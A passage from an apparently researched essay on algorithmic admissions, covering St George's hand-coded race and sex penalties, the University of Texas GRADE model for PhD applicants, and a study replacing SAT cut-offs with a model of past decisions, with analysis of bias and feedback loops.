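Applicants used the national form of the Universities Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), which had no question about race. The program therefore used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Franglen used these proxies to create a column for group membership, whereas in the invented example of two schools, a proxy caused harm after someone had deleted that column.

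According to IEEE Spectrum, the commission found that a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average. Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist at the school, helped to expose the program. In a blog post written more than thirty years later, he recalls seeing one applicant's score change from 19 to 37 when the operator switched the entry from a white man to a non-white woman. The operator explained that the school would interview the first and reject the second. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties in IEEE Spectrum. High scores were evidently bad, so the program must have added penalty points, although IEEE Spectrum describes it as subtracting them.

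Surnames are a fairly accurate guide to ethnic origin. *Identifying medical school applicants from ethnic minorities* compared independent judges' classification of surnames with how applicants described themselves. The judges correctly identified 84 percent of the minority applicants and wrongly identified 3 percent of the others as minority applicants. Place of birth identified only a third of minority applicants, since many were born in Britain. Suppose 263 of 1,000 applicants belong to ethnic minorities, about the national proportion in 1990. A penalty based on surnames classified this accurately would fall on about 220 of them and about 22 white applicants. The 40 or so minority applicants it missed would probably include many Black Caribbean applicants with British surnames.

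### Rules set by hand

Later writers often present St George's as an early case of machine learning. *Incident 43* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, calls the program an "AI system" and lists previous admission and rejection decisions as its data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the old admission files "training data" that showed the program which characteristics went with admission.

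Franglen saw this in the files and then wrote the rules. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, quote the commission's account of how Franglen adjusted the program. They point out that the programmer consciously included sex and ethnicity, each with a negative weight, whereas a modern system often finds such correlations automatically.

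The program was still a model of the committee, because Franglen was trying to do by hand what logistic regression does by calculation. But a person had to decide that applicants should lose points for being women and then type that in, so at least one member of staff knew about the penalty from the start. With machine learning, an institution can acquire the same penalty without anyone noticing. Regression also estimates the average penalty the committee applied, with a margin of error. Franglen had no such estimate and changed the rules until the overall match looked good enough, so it is unclear how closely any single rule matched the committee.

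### The complaint and the inquiry

Several people at the school knew about the program's rules before the commission did. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, the junior administrator who operated it, complained internally that it discriminated. A line manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier, who was known for work on discrimination, would not hear of it. IEEE Spectrum also describes an internal review by staff worried about how few successful applicants came from minorities. The staff noticed that name and place of birth affected the score. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

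Collier had meanwhile noticed handwritten numbers on the forms of applicants who came for interview, and wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students. The dean replied to one letter but did not answer the question, and remarked in a corridor that Collier would not understand the program. In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open door while Evans was entering applications, and asked Evans to change the sex and race on the screen. Franglen came in during the conversation and answered "It used to be worse" when he was told that the program was illegal.

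Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school, reported the program to the commission. Lowry and Macpherson say the commission received the information in December. In February 1988 the commission concluded that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds, contrary to the Race Relations Act 1976. Lowry and Macpherson say it also found sex discrimination. They estimate that up to 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year were refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

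Sixty is 3 percent of the applicants but 12 percent of the number of interviews. If the school had interviewed those 60 people and made offers at its usual rate, about 42 of them would have received offers. Over the four years that Collier says the program was in use, as many as 240 people may have lost an interview.

The commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice but decided against it. The school had cooperated fully, and it tried to contact people who might have suffered. By the time of the editorial, it had offered places to three applicants it had previously turned down. Three places is a small remedy, even if the true number of lost interviews was far below 240. Anyone rejected in 1982 would have been several years into another course or career by then. Colleagues ostracised Collier for damaging the school's reputation.

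The commission's recommendations dealt mostly with people. Lowry and Macpherson list these:

- everyone who takes part in selection should find out what any program they use contains;
- selectors should have training in the risk of discrimination;
- nobody should have sole responsibility for any stage;
- the UCCA form should include a question on racial origin.

### Did the program add any bias?

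Lowry and Macpherson write that the program "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system." The commission also said that it replicated discrimination the selectors already practised. The panel was very likely biased, since Franglen derived the penalties from studying its choices and had no obvious reason to invent them. The penalties did not stand in for a legitimate concern either. Lowry and Macpherson consider whether selectors might have worried about applicants' English, but reject the idea because everyone applying on a UCCA form would have had a good command of it.

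Their evidence that the program added nothing is the high correlation, and this is weaker than it looks. Suppose a program copies a panel's scores exactly, except that it takes extra points off one group, which makes up a share *q* of applicants and which the panel scored like everyone else. If the extra penalty is *d* standard deviations of the panel's scores, the correlation between program and panel is

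$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q(1-q)d^2}}$$

With a fifth of applicants in the group, the correlation stays at .95 even when *d* is about 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve and a quarter of all applicants get interviews, a penalty of that size cuts the group's chance of an interview from 25 percent to about 9 percent. A program could therefore have passed the test that St George's used while introducing severe discrimination that the panel never practised. It could also have reduced the panel's discrimination, and no one could have told from the correlation.

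The school could have run a better test, because it had two sets of gradings for the 1979 applicants. It could have compared the average gap between men and women in each set, and done the same for European and non-European names. Neither the editorial nor IEEE Spectrum mentions such a comparison. The figure of 60 doesn't settle the question either, because it is relative to fair selection, not to what the panel would have done. Franglen's "It used to be worse" could refer to the panel or to an earlier version of the program.

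Even if the program had copied the panel's average penalty perfectly, it would have treated applicants differently from the panel, because it applied the penalty to every file without the panel's random variation. The penalties also no longer depended on who sat on the panel. A fairer assessor who joined in 1983 would have had no effect on the first selection unless somebody rewrote the rules.

### What a written rule made possible

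The program also made the discrimination much easier to prove. Collier changed two entries in an application, kept everything else the same, and saw the result immediately. Nobody can do this with a selection panel, because assessors who see the same form again under a different name will remember it and may well guess the purpose. Even a large statistical study leaves room to argue that rejected applicants were weaker in some way the researchers didn't measure. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a program. In a reply to a reader, Collier likewise says that St George's stood out because the part played by racist people "was quantified."

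This is a good argument for writing selection rules down, but the history of the complaint shows that a written rule does little by itself. The rules existed for years, and the people who examined them either saw no problem, accepted Franglen's assurances or kept quiet when told to. One of the commission's main criticisms was that many staff did not know what the program contained and that those who did failed to report it. IEEE Spectrum adds that many regarded the program as unquestionable. Applicants, who had the most reason to object, could not see the rules. The rules finally came to light because an office door was open and the person who walked past had been studying discrimination for years and was willing to go to an outside body.

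Collier's test also depended on the program having explicit entries for sex and race. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how an organisation that wanted to hide discrimination could penalise a postal code where most residents belong to one ethnic group. If St George's had done that, Collier would have had no entry for race to change. An investigator would have had to compare selection rates between groups, which requires knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. This is a practical reason to ask about it on the form, as the commission proposed, though Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities should mean identifying them.

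### Other medical schools

St George's did not look especially discriminatory among London medical schools. In 1986 Burke and Collier published a survey of the names of students taking final examinations at 11 of these schools between 1982 and 1984. At St George's 12 percent had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster and 16 percent at the Royal Free. Burke and Collier concluded that racial and sexual discrimination operated in selection at the London colleges. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the schools with lower figures were doing.

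The survey could not answer that question. A school where 12 percent of students have non-European names may be discriminating if 25 percent of its equally qualified applicants have them, and a school with 5 percent may be fair if few such people apply. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* cites the St George's inquiry as evidence that a high proportion of minority students does not prove that admissions are fair. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the proportion among applicants was unobtainable because the application form had no question about race. St George's could probably have estimated its own figure, because its program had classified every applicant by race to calculate the score.

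Better evidence came from a study of 6,901 people who applied to medical school in 1990, covering all 28 schools in the United Kingdom. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, found that minority applicants were less likely to get a place, partly because they had lower qualifications and applied later. After allowing for these and some other differences, they were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). Times Higher Education's *Skewed selection needs rethink* reports this as "46 per cent" less likely, but the correct figure is about a third. Minority applicants did significantly worse at 12 schools.

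Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. If the gap had come from an unmeasured difference between white and minority applicants, such as the schools they went to, origin should have been the better predictor, because a surname is only an imperfect sign of it. McManus and colleagues concluded that selectors were discriminating directly, by judging origin from the name. Franglen's program had also used names this way. The finding doesn't show how large the St George's panel's own penalty was in 1979, but it makes it more plausible that a panel reading forms would have applied one.

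McManus and colleagues found that minority applicants' disadvantage was smaller by 1990 than it had been in 1986, and The Independent reported that women were no longer at a disadvantage in the study's data. Among people who applied before taking A levels, the national school-leaving examinations, the remaining gap arose because selectors gave less credit to referees' estimates of minority applicants' grades. McManus and colleagues proposed leaving those estimates off the form, selecting students after A-level results were known, and making application forms anonymous.

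Anonymous forms would have removed most of what Franglen's program used to infer race, since place of birth alone identifies only about a third of minority applicants. Schools could use them and still ask the commission's question on racial origin, provided the answer goes to whoever monitors selection rates and not to the selectors.

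## The GRADE system at the University of Texas at Austin, 2013 to 2020

Geoffrey Franglen spent years adjusting rules by hand to match the selectors' decisions at St George's. By 2012, a graduate student could fit a model of a committee's decisions within a year and run it on a desktop computer. Austin Waters did this for the computer science PhD programme at the University of Texas at Austin, working with Professor Risto Miikkulainen. The department used their system, GRADE (GRaduate ADmissions Evaluator), from 2013 to 2019, and its scores determined how closely the faculty read each file.

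In the early 1990s the department received about 200 PhD applications a year and gave every file at least two readers. Files on which readers disagreed got as many as five. Each reader scored the applicant from 0 to 5 and wrote a comment to justify the score. By 2013 there were 588 applicants and nine people on the committee.

### What went into the model

Waters and Miikkulainen trained GRADE on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labelled as admitted or rejected. They converted each application into 427 numbers.

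GRADE converted test scores and grades to percentiles, then split them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant's score on the quantitative part of the GRE reached the 70th, 80th or 90th percentile. Because each question has its own weight, the model can learn that reaching the 80th percentile matters more than reaching the 90th. GRADE learned a similar pattern, in which higher quantitative scores helped, but by less and less.

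Colleges were harder to encode, because applicants came from 714 of them and most appeared only a few times. For each one, GRADE used the committee's own record of admitting people from it, pulled towards a typical value when the record was short. If the committee had admitted $n^+$ applicants from a college and rejected $n^-$, the estimated chance of admission was

$$\frac{\alpha+n^+}{\alpha+\beta+n^++n^-}$$

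where α and β set the starting estimate for a college nobody had applied from. With α = 1 and β = 9, an unknown college starts at 10 percent. One with no admissions from ten applicants falls to 5 percent, and one with five from ten rises to 30 percent. The model received this estimate as log odds. It also received a reputation label of "elite", "good" or "other", based on a survey of the department's faculty. If the committee had been unfair to a college's graduates in the past, that history therefore counted directly against the next person to apply from there.

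A program reduced the words in recommendation letters to their stems, pooled each applicant's letters and discarded the word order. It then compressed the word counts into 50 numbers, each summarising words that tend to occur together. Waters and Miikkulainen tried the same with applicants' statements of purpose but left them out because they did not improve the predictions. They also had no reliable way to extract publications, awards, the identity of the letter writers or the applicant's undergraduate subject, so they told reviewers to look out for these.

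### The penalty and the weights

GRADE is a logistic regression with one addition. The fitting procedure minimises

$$-\sum_i \left[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part measures how badly the model fits the past decisions. The second part, called an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights $w_j$. An input gets a weight of exactly zero when any other weight would add more to the penalty than it would improve the fit. Waters and Miikkulainen chose λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth.

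The penalty left 58 of the 427 inputs with any weight. A short list like this is less likely to fit accidents of the training data, and people can read it. Another method, the support vector machine, predicted nearly as well, but they rejected it because it gives weight to almost everything. These are the main patterns they found:

| Input | Effect on the predicted chance of admission |
|---|---|
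| Undergraduate grades | Higher is better; an average of B+ or lower made admission very unlikely |
| Last college attended | The committee's past record with it was among the largest weights |
| Very high grades at an elite university | Extra boost |
| GRE quantitative score | Higher is better; below the 80th percentile, admission was very unlikely |
| GRE verbal score | Helped only with a high quantitative score |
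| Machine learning, AI or robotics as research area | Lowered it, because many good applicants chose these areas |
| Letters with words such as "best", "award" and "research" | Raised it |
| Letters with words such as "good", "class" and "programming" | Lowered it |
| Graduate grades | No weight |

The weights on words in the recommendation letters suggest that the faculty preferred research potential to technical competence, which is a sensible policy for a PhD programme. But a referee who has never supervised research will tend to write about classes and programming, so the same weights would lower the score of a good student from a college where undergraduates do not do research.

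### The score and the comment

GRADE showed reviewers a score on the scale they already used, rather than a probability. It ranked each applicant among all past and present applicants and converted the percentile to a score. The 49.5th percentile became 3.5, the 78.8th became 4.0 and the 96.8th became 4.5, with linear interpolation between these points. The department had derived this conversion table from its own past scores, and human reviewers had the same table in their instructions.

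With each score, GRADE gave a short comment naming the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. To measure the strength of the letters, for example, it calculated the applicant's chance of admission, then substituted every other applicant's letters one at a time and averaged the results. If the chance was 30 percent with the real letters and averaged 18 percent with the others, the letters had a strength of +12 points. The comment explained the model's prediction the way a colleague would explain a judgement, but it was based only on differences in the predicted chance of admission.

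### One file in the 2013 season

Suppose someone with decent test scores, ordinary grades and one published paper applied in 2013 from a small college that had no previous applicants to the department. GRADE does not take the paper into account and gives the file a score of 3.6, which puts it at about the 55th percentile.

The department sorted its 588 files by score. It treated the 27 above 4.4 as likely admissions, the 148 between 3.83 and 4.4 as possible admissions, and the 413 at or below 3.83 as likely rejections. Each committee member received about three files from the top band, 16 from the middle and 46 from the bottom. Only the middle band required a full review. For files in the other two bands, the reviewer checked the model's score against information the model didn't have, such as awards, publications or an unusual home institution.

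The invented applicant is in the bottom band, so a reviewer opens the file with the 3.6 and the comment already on the screen. If the reviewer agrees with the score, they enter nothing and the 3.6 stands. If they notice the paper and disagree, they must complete a full review. If that review gives a score of 4.1, it differs from the model's score by more than 0.2, so the file can go to a second reader even if it is not near the borderline. The committee sent 103 files to this second round, then sorted all the applicants again and settled the final list at a meeting, based on how many students each research area could take.

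A reviewer who agreed with a low score spent about four minutes on the check, while one who disagreed spent about 20 more on a full review. Weak files also got less attention under King's system at Harvard, but readers there scored each file independently and could ask for a second opinion just by pressing a button.

### How well it matched the committee

In 2013 the committee admitted 92 applicants and rejected 496. (The paper gives 546 rejections, which doesn't match its own total.) GRADE's predictions agreed with 87.1 percent of the decisions. Rejecting everyone would have agreed with 84.4 percent, or about 16 fewer decisions.

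Waters and Miikkulainen say that the accuracy figure means little by itself, and they looked at the two kinds of error separately. GRADE could pick out about a tenth of the admitted applicants without a mistake, and about half of the rejected applicants while including almost nobody the committee had admitted. The second result was their main evidence that the system would not miss good candidates, and the reviewers' checks were the safeguard.

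However, half of the rejected applicants is about 248 people, and the bottom band held 413, so the cut-off reached well past the region where the model made almost no false rejections. The department relied on four-minute checks to catch any false rejections among the other 165 or so. The largest disagreements were also at the bottom, where GRADE scored some applicants between 1 and 2 whom reviewers had scored between 2 and 4. Waters and Miikkulainen suggest that these applicants had publications or other strengths that the model could not take into account, but add that the committee rejected many of them anyway.

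Reviewers' scores fell within 0.2 of GRADE's on 40 percent of files, while two human reviewers agreed with each other to within 0.2 on 50.3 percent. This is a respectable result given that GRADE couldn't read CVs. But the 2013 reviewers could see GRADE's score before they gave their own, which probably raised the agreement. The 2012 season would have been a better test, because the department ran GRADE alongside the normal process and hid its output from reviewers. The paper gives no accuracy figures for that year.

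Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that GRADE cut reviewing time in 2013 by 74 percent, to 145 hours from 549 under the old process. In 2011 the committee had written 1,125 reviews of 545 files, about two per applicant. In 2013 it needed 362 full reviews for 588 files, and another 362 files got only a check.

Two choices make that figure look better. It leaves out 150 reviews by committee members who ignored the chair's instructions and read files in full. It also relies on an estimate that each review would have taken a third longer without GRADE's ranking and comments. With the extra reviews counted and that estimate dropped, reviewing took about 195 hours instead of 404, still a saving of a little over half. According to the paper, the extra reviews did not change any result. They do suggest that some of the faculty were uneasy about checking files so quickly.

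### Sex and ethnicity

GRADE did not use sex or ethnicity to score applicants. In a separate experiment, Waters and Miikkulainen added sex, ethnicity and national origin as inputs, and the fitted model gave all of them zero weight. They concluded that the department's admissions decisions "are based on academic merit". In The Register's article on the dispute, *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), Miikkulainen repeated the argument, saying that the zero weights meant reviewers had not used these traits.

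The experiment was worth doing, and it does count against a large, direct penalty of the kind that St George's applied. It cannot support the wider conclusion, because of how an L1 penalty works. For a yes-or-no input such as being a woman, the weight is zero whenever

$$\left|\sum_{i\in G}(y_i-p_i)\right|\le\lambda$$

where *G* is the set of women among past applicants. The sum is the number of women the committee admitted minus the number that the rest of the model predicts. Suppose λ is 5, and the model predicts 12 admissions among 100 women but the committee admitted 8. The shortfall is 4, so the model gives sex no weight, even though the committee admitted a third fewer women than their files would predict. Small groups are the easiest to miss, because even a severe penalty on a small group may cost it only a few admissions. Waters and Miikkulainen do not report λ, so the size of the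 gap that their test could have missed is unknown.

The prediction of 12 may also already be too low. If the committee had undervalued graduates of women's colleges, the model would have learned this from past decisions on their applicants. The colleges would then have acted as proxies for sex, leaving no gap for the sex variable to explain. Julia Stoyanovich told Higher Ed Dive that models trained on past admissions repeat unequal decisions and also legitimize them. Treating a zero weight as proof of merit comes close to legitimizing those decisions.

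### The Maryland talk

GRADE attracted little outside attention for seven years. Then the physics department at the University of Maryland invited Waters and Miikkulainen to give an online talk on 1 December 2020. The day before, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the system on Twitter, and the thread spread widely.

At the talk, faculty members objected that what a committee wants changes from year to year and that letters deserve thoughtful reading. Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland department, said he was shocked. According to Inside Higher Ed, he told the speakers that their model built in "whatever bias your committee had in 2013" and that Texas had used it ever since. Rolston also doubted that there was anything to check such a model against, since no one can look up whether an applicant should have been admitted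 the way a person can confirm that a picture shows a dog.

The university gave two different reasons for ending its use of GRADE. During the Maryland talk, its computer science department tweeted that it had phased the system out because it knew of "the potential to encode bias into ML-based systems like GRADE". The Graduate School later said, in a statement that Texas Standard published in full, that changes in data and software had made GRADE increasingly difficult to maintain. It also said that use of GRADE had ended in early 2020, months before the talk, so the public criticism cannot have been the cause. Both reasons may be true, but the maintenance explanation doesn't answer the critics' question.

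The statement also said that the department never used GRADE to admit or reject anyone, because at least one faculty member directly evaluated applicants at each stage. This is accurate but incomplete. For most applicants in 2013, the direct evaluation was a check of a few minutes by someone who already had the model's prediction. Applications later passed 1,200 a year, according to Inside Higher Ed, which would have made it harder to give many applicants a full reading.

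Some of the criticism was overstated. GRADE did use the letters, if crudely, and reviewers could open the whole file, but Musthafa said that it completely threw out the letters and personal statements through which applicants with weaker grades could make their case. The criticism is fairer for statements of purpose. The model ignored them, and the paper does not list them among the things to look for during a check, so a low-scoring applicant's statement may well have gone unread.

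Nobody has published an audit of how GRADE changed the make-up of the admitted classes. Manish Raghavan, then a doctoral student at Cornell who studied bias in algorithms, was surprised that the developers had apparently not compared scores between demographic groups. Without such figures, critics cannot show that GRADE made admissions less fair than the old process, and Miikkulainen's claim that the process added no bias rests mainly on the zero weights. The department had the data to make this comparison, since it had already fed applicants' sex and ethnicity to the model. It could also have asked reviewers who couldn't see the scores to read a random sample of low-scoring files in full each year. Reading a hundred files this way would have taken about 33 hours, a small part of the time GRADE saved.

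### Does a displayed score sway the reader?

Rolston thought the checks were a poor safeguard because being told that an algorithm had rejected someone would "inevitably bias the way you look at it". Two experiments have since tested versions of this claim and produced opposite results.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview for jobs in 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates. When they saw no AI recommendations, or unbiased ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. In some conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant did so.

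In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran an experiment during a real admissions cycle at a selective US university. They trained two similarly accurate models on past decisions from slightly different years. The models put 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

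The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point, but when the usual chance of admission is 4 percent, one point raises it by a quarter, which would matter to an applicant. The results for larger disagreements are erratic. Where the first model's score was higher by three tenths of the ranking, the university admitted 5.3 percent of applicants when officers saw that score and 1.6 percent when they saw the lower one. (The paper's table mistakenly gives this difference a minus sign.) Where the gap was five tenths, the university admitted fewer applicants when officers saw the higher score. So there is no sign that officers followed the score more closely as the gap grew.

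The field experiment is the better guide to how admissions professionals behave because the decisions were real. Participants in the hiring study chose between fictional candidates whose résumés were matched for quality, so they had little to go on except the recommendation. But the field experiment is still weak support for GRADE. The university in that experiment did not advance, reject or route any applicant on the score alone. Officers could use the score to decide which files to read first, or to flag ones that might otherwise get little attention. At Texas, the score determined whether a file got 20 minutes or four, and a reviewer with four minutes can miss a good applicant even if the score does not influence their judgment.

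Of the 440 files in the top and bottom bands, 362 never got a full review, so reviewers accepted the model's score on at least 82 percent of them. This doesn't show how far reviewers deferred to the model, because many of those applicants were probably as weak as GRADE predicted, and an independent reader would have agreed.

### When decisions become training data

A department that keeps its model up to date adds each year's decisions to the archive and refits the model. If the model affected those decisions, it then learns partly from itself, creating a feedback loop. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) warns of the same problem in hospitals, where clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model also change the data that later models learn from. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes it among people paid to correct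 labels suggested by an AI system.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. GRADE most closely matches what they call an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision changes the result before anyone records it. A low score leads to a quick check, which makes admission less likely, and the archive then records a rejection as if it were the committee's independent judgement. Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias. Which happens depends on how the score affects the decision.

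Suppose that 100 people apply each year from little-known colleges. The present committee, reading carefully with no score in view, would admit 20 of them. An earlier committee was prejudiced against those colleges and admitted 10, so the first model predicts 10 percent. The department refits the model every year to the latest season's decisions. The table compares two ways in which the score might matter:

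- **Persuasion:** reviewers read every file in full, but the number admitted ends up halfway between their own judgement and the model's prediction.
- **Routing:** reviewers ignore the score, but any group with a prediction under 15 percent gets only a quick check, which finds 12 of the 20 people whom a full reading would have admitted.

| Season | Persuasion: predicted | Persuasion: admitted | Routing: predicted | Routing: admitted |
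|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 12 | 12 |

Under persuasion, the shortfall caused by the old prejudice halves every year, and the group loses about 10 places in all before it disappears. Under routing, the shortfall never disappears. The model predicts 12 admissions and the committee makes 12, so eight good applicants lose out every year even though nobody on the committee is prejudiced any more. The agreement figures would not reveal this, because from the second season the prediction for this group is exactly right.

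GRADE influenced decisions mostly by helping determine how much review each file received. In the 2012 trial, the department first gave each file one full review. If that reviewer and GRADE both favoured rejection, nobody read the file again. The 2012 decisions then went into the training data for the 2013 model, so GRADE had begun to affect its own training data before reviewers ever saw a score.

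Careful human reviews can break the feedback loop if they cover the right files. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses models retrained on a mixture of cases labelled by people and by the previous model, and assumes that both come from the same population. At Texas in 2013, however, 226 files had at least one full review and 362 had only a check, and the model's scores largely determined which files got a full review. The archive therefore gained careful judgements mainly about applicants whom the model already rated fairly well, and fewest about those it was most likely to have underrated.

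It isn't publicly known whether the department kept retraining GRADE after 2013. Waters and Miikkulainen expected the predictions to improve as each year's decisions were added, which suggests they planned to retrain it. The university declined to tell The Register whether it stored applicants' data for retraining or told applicants about the algorithm. Rolston assumed that the model stayed the same. If it did, there was no feedback loop, but the old preferences would not have faded either. In the persuasion example, if nobody updates the model, applicants from little-known colleges lose five places every year, or 35 over the seven seasons that GRADE was in use.

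## Replacing test-score cut-offs with a model of past decisions

Texas used GRADE mainly to save reading time. In the 2023 study of 13,248 undergraduate applications, Lee and colleagues instead asked whether a model of a college's past decisions would sort its files better than the SAT scores it already used. The SAT is a standardised test for US college applicants. Staff would still read every file, so the sorting would decide only which ones they read first.

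### The SAT rule and its replacement

The applications came from the 2019–20 season. In the early round, which commits applicants to enrol if the college accepts them, 1,508 people applied and 28.1 percent got in. Another 11,740 applied in the regular round, and 9.4 percent got in. Before reading began, the admissions office divided the files into top, middle and bottom groups using test scores and a few demographic markers. Staff and seasonal readers started with the top group, which contained 56.6 percent of the applicants and 83.1 percent of those the college admitted.

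Women made up 28.5 percent of the top group but 51.4 percent of the final class, and under-represented minorities made up 8.8 percent of the group but 30.0 percent of the class. Then the COVID-19 pandemic closed test centres, and the college stopped requiring scores, which had been the rule's main input.

Lee and colleagues built their model without SAT, ACT or English-proficiency scores, to imitate an admissions season when applicants didn't have to submit them. They kept optional subject-test scores and most other fields in the Common Application, including grades, class rank, activities, race, sex, parents' education and whether the applicant was the child of an alumnus. They removed names, addresses and high school names, and excluded applicants the college had recruited as athletes or for officer training before they applied.

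The test data had 2,650 applicants, and the SAT rule put 1,509 of them in the top group. Lee and colleagues ranked all the applicants by predicted chance of admission, took the first 1,509, and counted how many of the 309 admitted applicants were in each of the two groups of 1,509. The table converts their percentages into numbers of applicants.

| Way of choosing 1,509 files | Admitted people included | Under-represented minorities | Women | Alumni's children |
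|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | about 176 | 14.6% | 29.2% | 3.0% |
| SAT rule | 255 | 8.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Model | 284 | 22.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Model with SAT and ACT scores added | 286 | 20.3% | 40.8% | 5.0% |
| Model without personal characteristics | 269 | 14.6% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| *The admitted class, for comparison* | 309 | 26.9% | 45.3% | 9.1% |

At the other end of the ranking, the SAT rule's bottom group contained 30 of the admitted people and the model's contained 14.

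About half of the model's advantage over the SAT rule depended on the columns for race, sex, family background and region. It found 29 more admitted people than the rule did, but only 14 more without those columns, and a difference of 14 could plausibly be due to chance. Kizilcec and Joachims, with other colleagues, later tested removing only race.

### What beating the SAT rule shows

A rule scores well in this comparison if it puts many of the people the committee admitted into its top group. Lee and colleagues had fitted the model to the same committee's decisions in the same season, but nobody had fitted the SAT rule to them, so the model was almost certain to score better. The size of the difference is more interesting. The SAT rule left 54 of the 309 admitted people outside the top group, while the model left out 25. That is a real improvement if a college reads the top group first,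 while most places are still open.

This improvement, however, is in predicting the committee's decisions. The study did not follow anyone into college, so it can't show whether the applicants the model moved up would have done better there than those it moved down. An admissions office that distrusted its past choices would learn little from the 284.

The decisions were not independent of the SAT rule either. Because readers started with the top group and worked towards a target number of admissions, a high SAT score could have helped an applicant just by getting the file read earlier. GRADE's scores affected the Texas archive in a similar way. Any such effect would have made the SAT rule look better than it was and left traces of it in the new model's training data. Adding SAT and ACT scores to the model helped it identify only two more admitted applicants. The scores may have had little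 separate influence on the committee, or the other inputs may already have contained most of the same information.

Lee and colleagues criticise earlier studies for reporting a model's accuracy without a meaningful baseline. Their own study improves on this by comparing the model with an SAT rule, but that rule is easy to beat. They did not test a simple formula of the kind Dawes favoured, such as an equally weighted sum of grades, class rank and subject-test results. Such a formula might have closed some of the gap between 255 and 284, and the college could have published it on its website.

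### Resembling the last class

According to the study's abstract, the model's selections match the demographic composition of the last admitted class. They are closer to it than the SAT rule's selections were, but the match is only approximate. Women made up 40.0 percent of the model's top group, compared with 45.3 percent of the admitted people in the test data and 51.4 percent of the whole year's class.

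The percentages imply that the model put about 89 percent of under-represented minority applicants in the top group, compared with 34 percent under the SAT rule. It put about 51 percent of everyone else there. The committee had admitted about 21 percent of these minority applicants and 10 percent of the others.

The model treated alumni's children the same way. The committee admitted roughly 35 percent of them, against 11 percent of other applicants, and the model put about 95 percent of them in its top group. They made up 5.0 percent of that group, compared with 3.6 percent under the SAT rule and 9.1 percent of the last class. The study's measure counts this as a success too, because the model came closer than the SAT rule to the class's share. Plenty of people would welcome the model's effect on minority applicants and object to its effect on alumni's children, but the measure treats both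 effects alike because its standard is resemblance to the last class.

A college could also admit a class that resembles the last one without knowing anything about applicants' merit. It could give each group the same share of places as last year and fill them by lottery within the group. The new class would then match the last one exactly on the traits used to define the groups.

Lee and colleagues ran a more demanding check on the ten equal groups they proposed in place of the old three. In each group, they compared the average predicted chance of admission with the share of applicants who were admitted. The correlation across the groups was .998 overall, .996 for women and .985 for under-represented minorities. They also report that the predicted and actual rates were close, which the correlation alone can't show because it would be just as high if every prediction were double the true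 rate. This match between predicted and actual rates, called calibration, lets an admissions office tell its readers roughly how many admissions to expect from a pile of files. Because the actual rates come from the committee's own decisions, good calibration is not evidence that they are fair.

The predictions were much less informative about individuals. Most rejected applicants had predictions near zero, but admitted applicants' predictions were spread across the whole range. Lee and colleagues think this is mostly because human readers had material that the model lacked. They point out that in a group with a 90 percent admission rate, nine applicants in ten might be certain to get in and the tenth certain not to, and the model couldn't distinguish them. They therefore recommend that officers see only an applicant's group, not the predicted probability.

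They also suggest that a college could use the model to depart from past decisions instead of imitating them. It could aim to double the admission rate in the lowest groups, which would push staff to look for good applicants who don't fit the usual pattern. As they say, it would take a randomised trial to find out whether any of this changes who gets in. The 2026 field experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues had no group of officers working without a score, so that question is still open.

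### Residency interviews at New York University

New doctors in the United States train in hospital jobs called residencies, and popular programmes get thousands of applications for a few hundred interviews. Many programmes screen applicants by their scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which was not designed for that purpose. Jesse Burk-Rafel, a physician at New York University (NYU), and colleagues built an alternative, which they describe in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Decision Support Tool* (2021).

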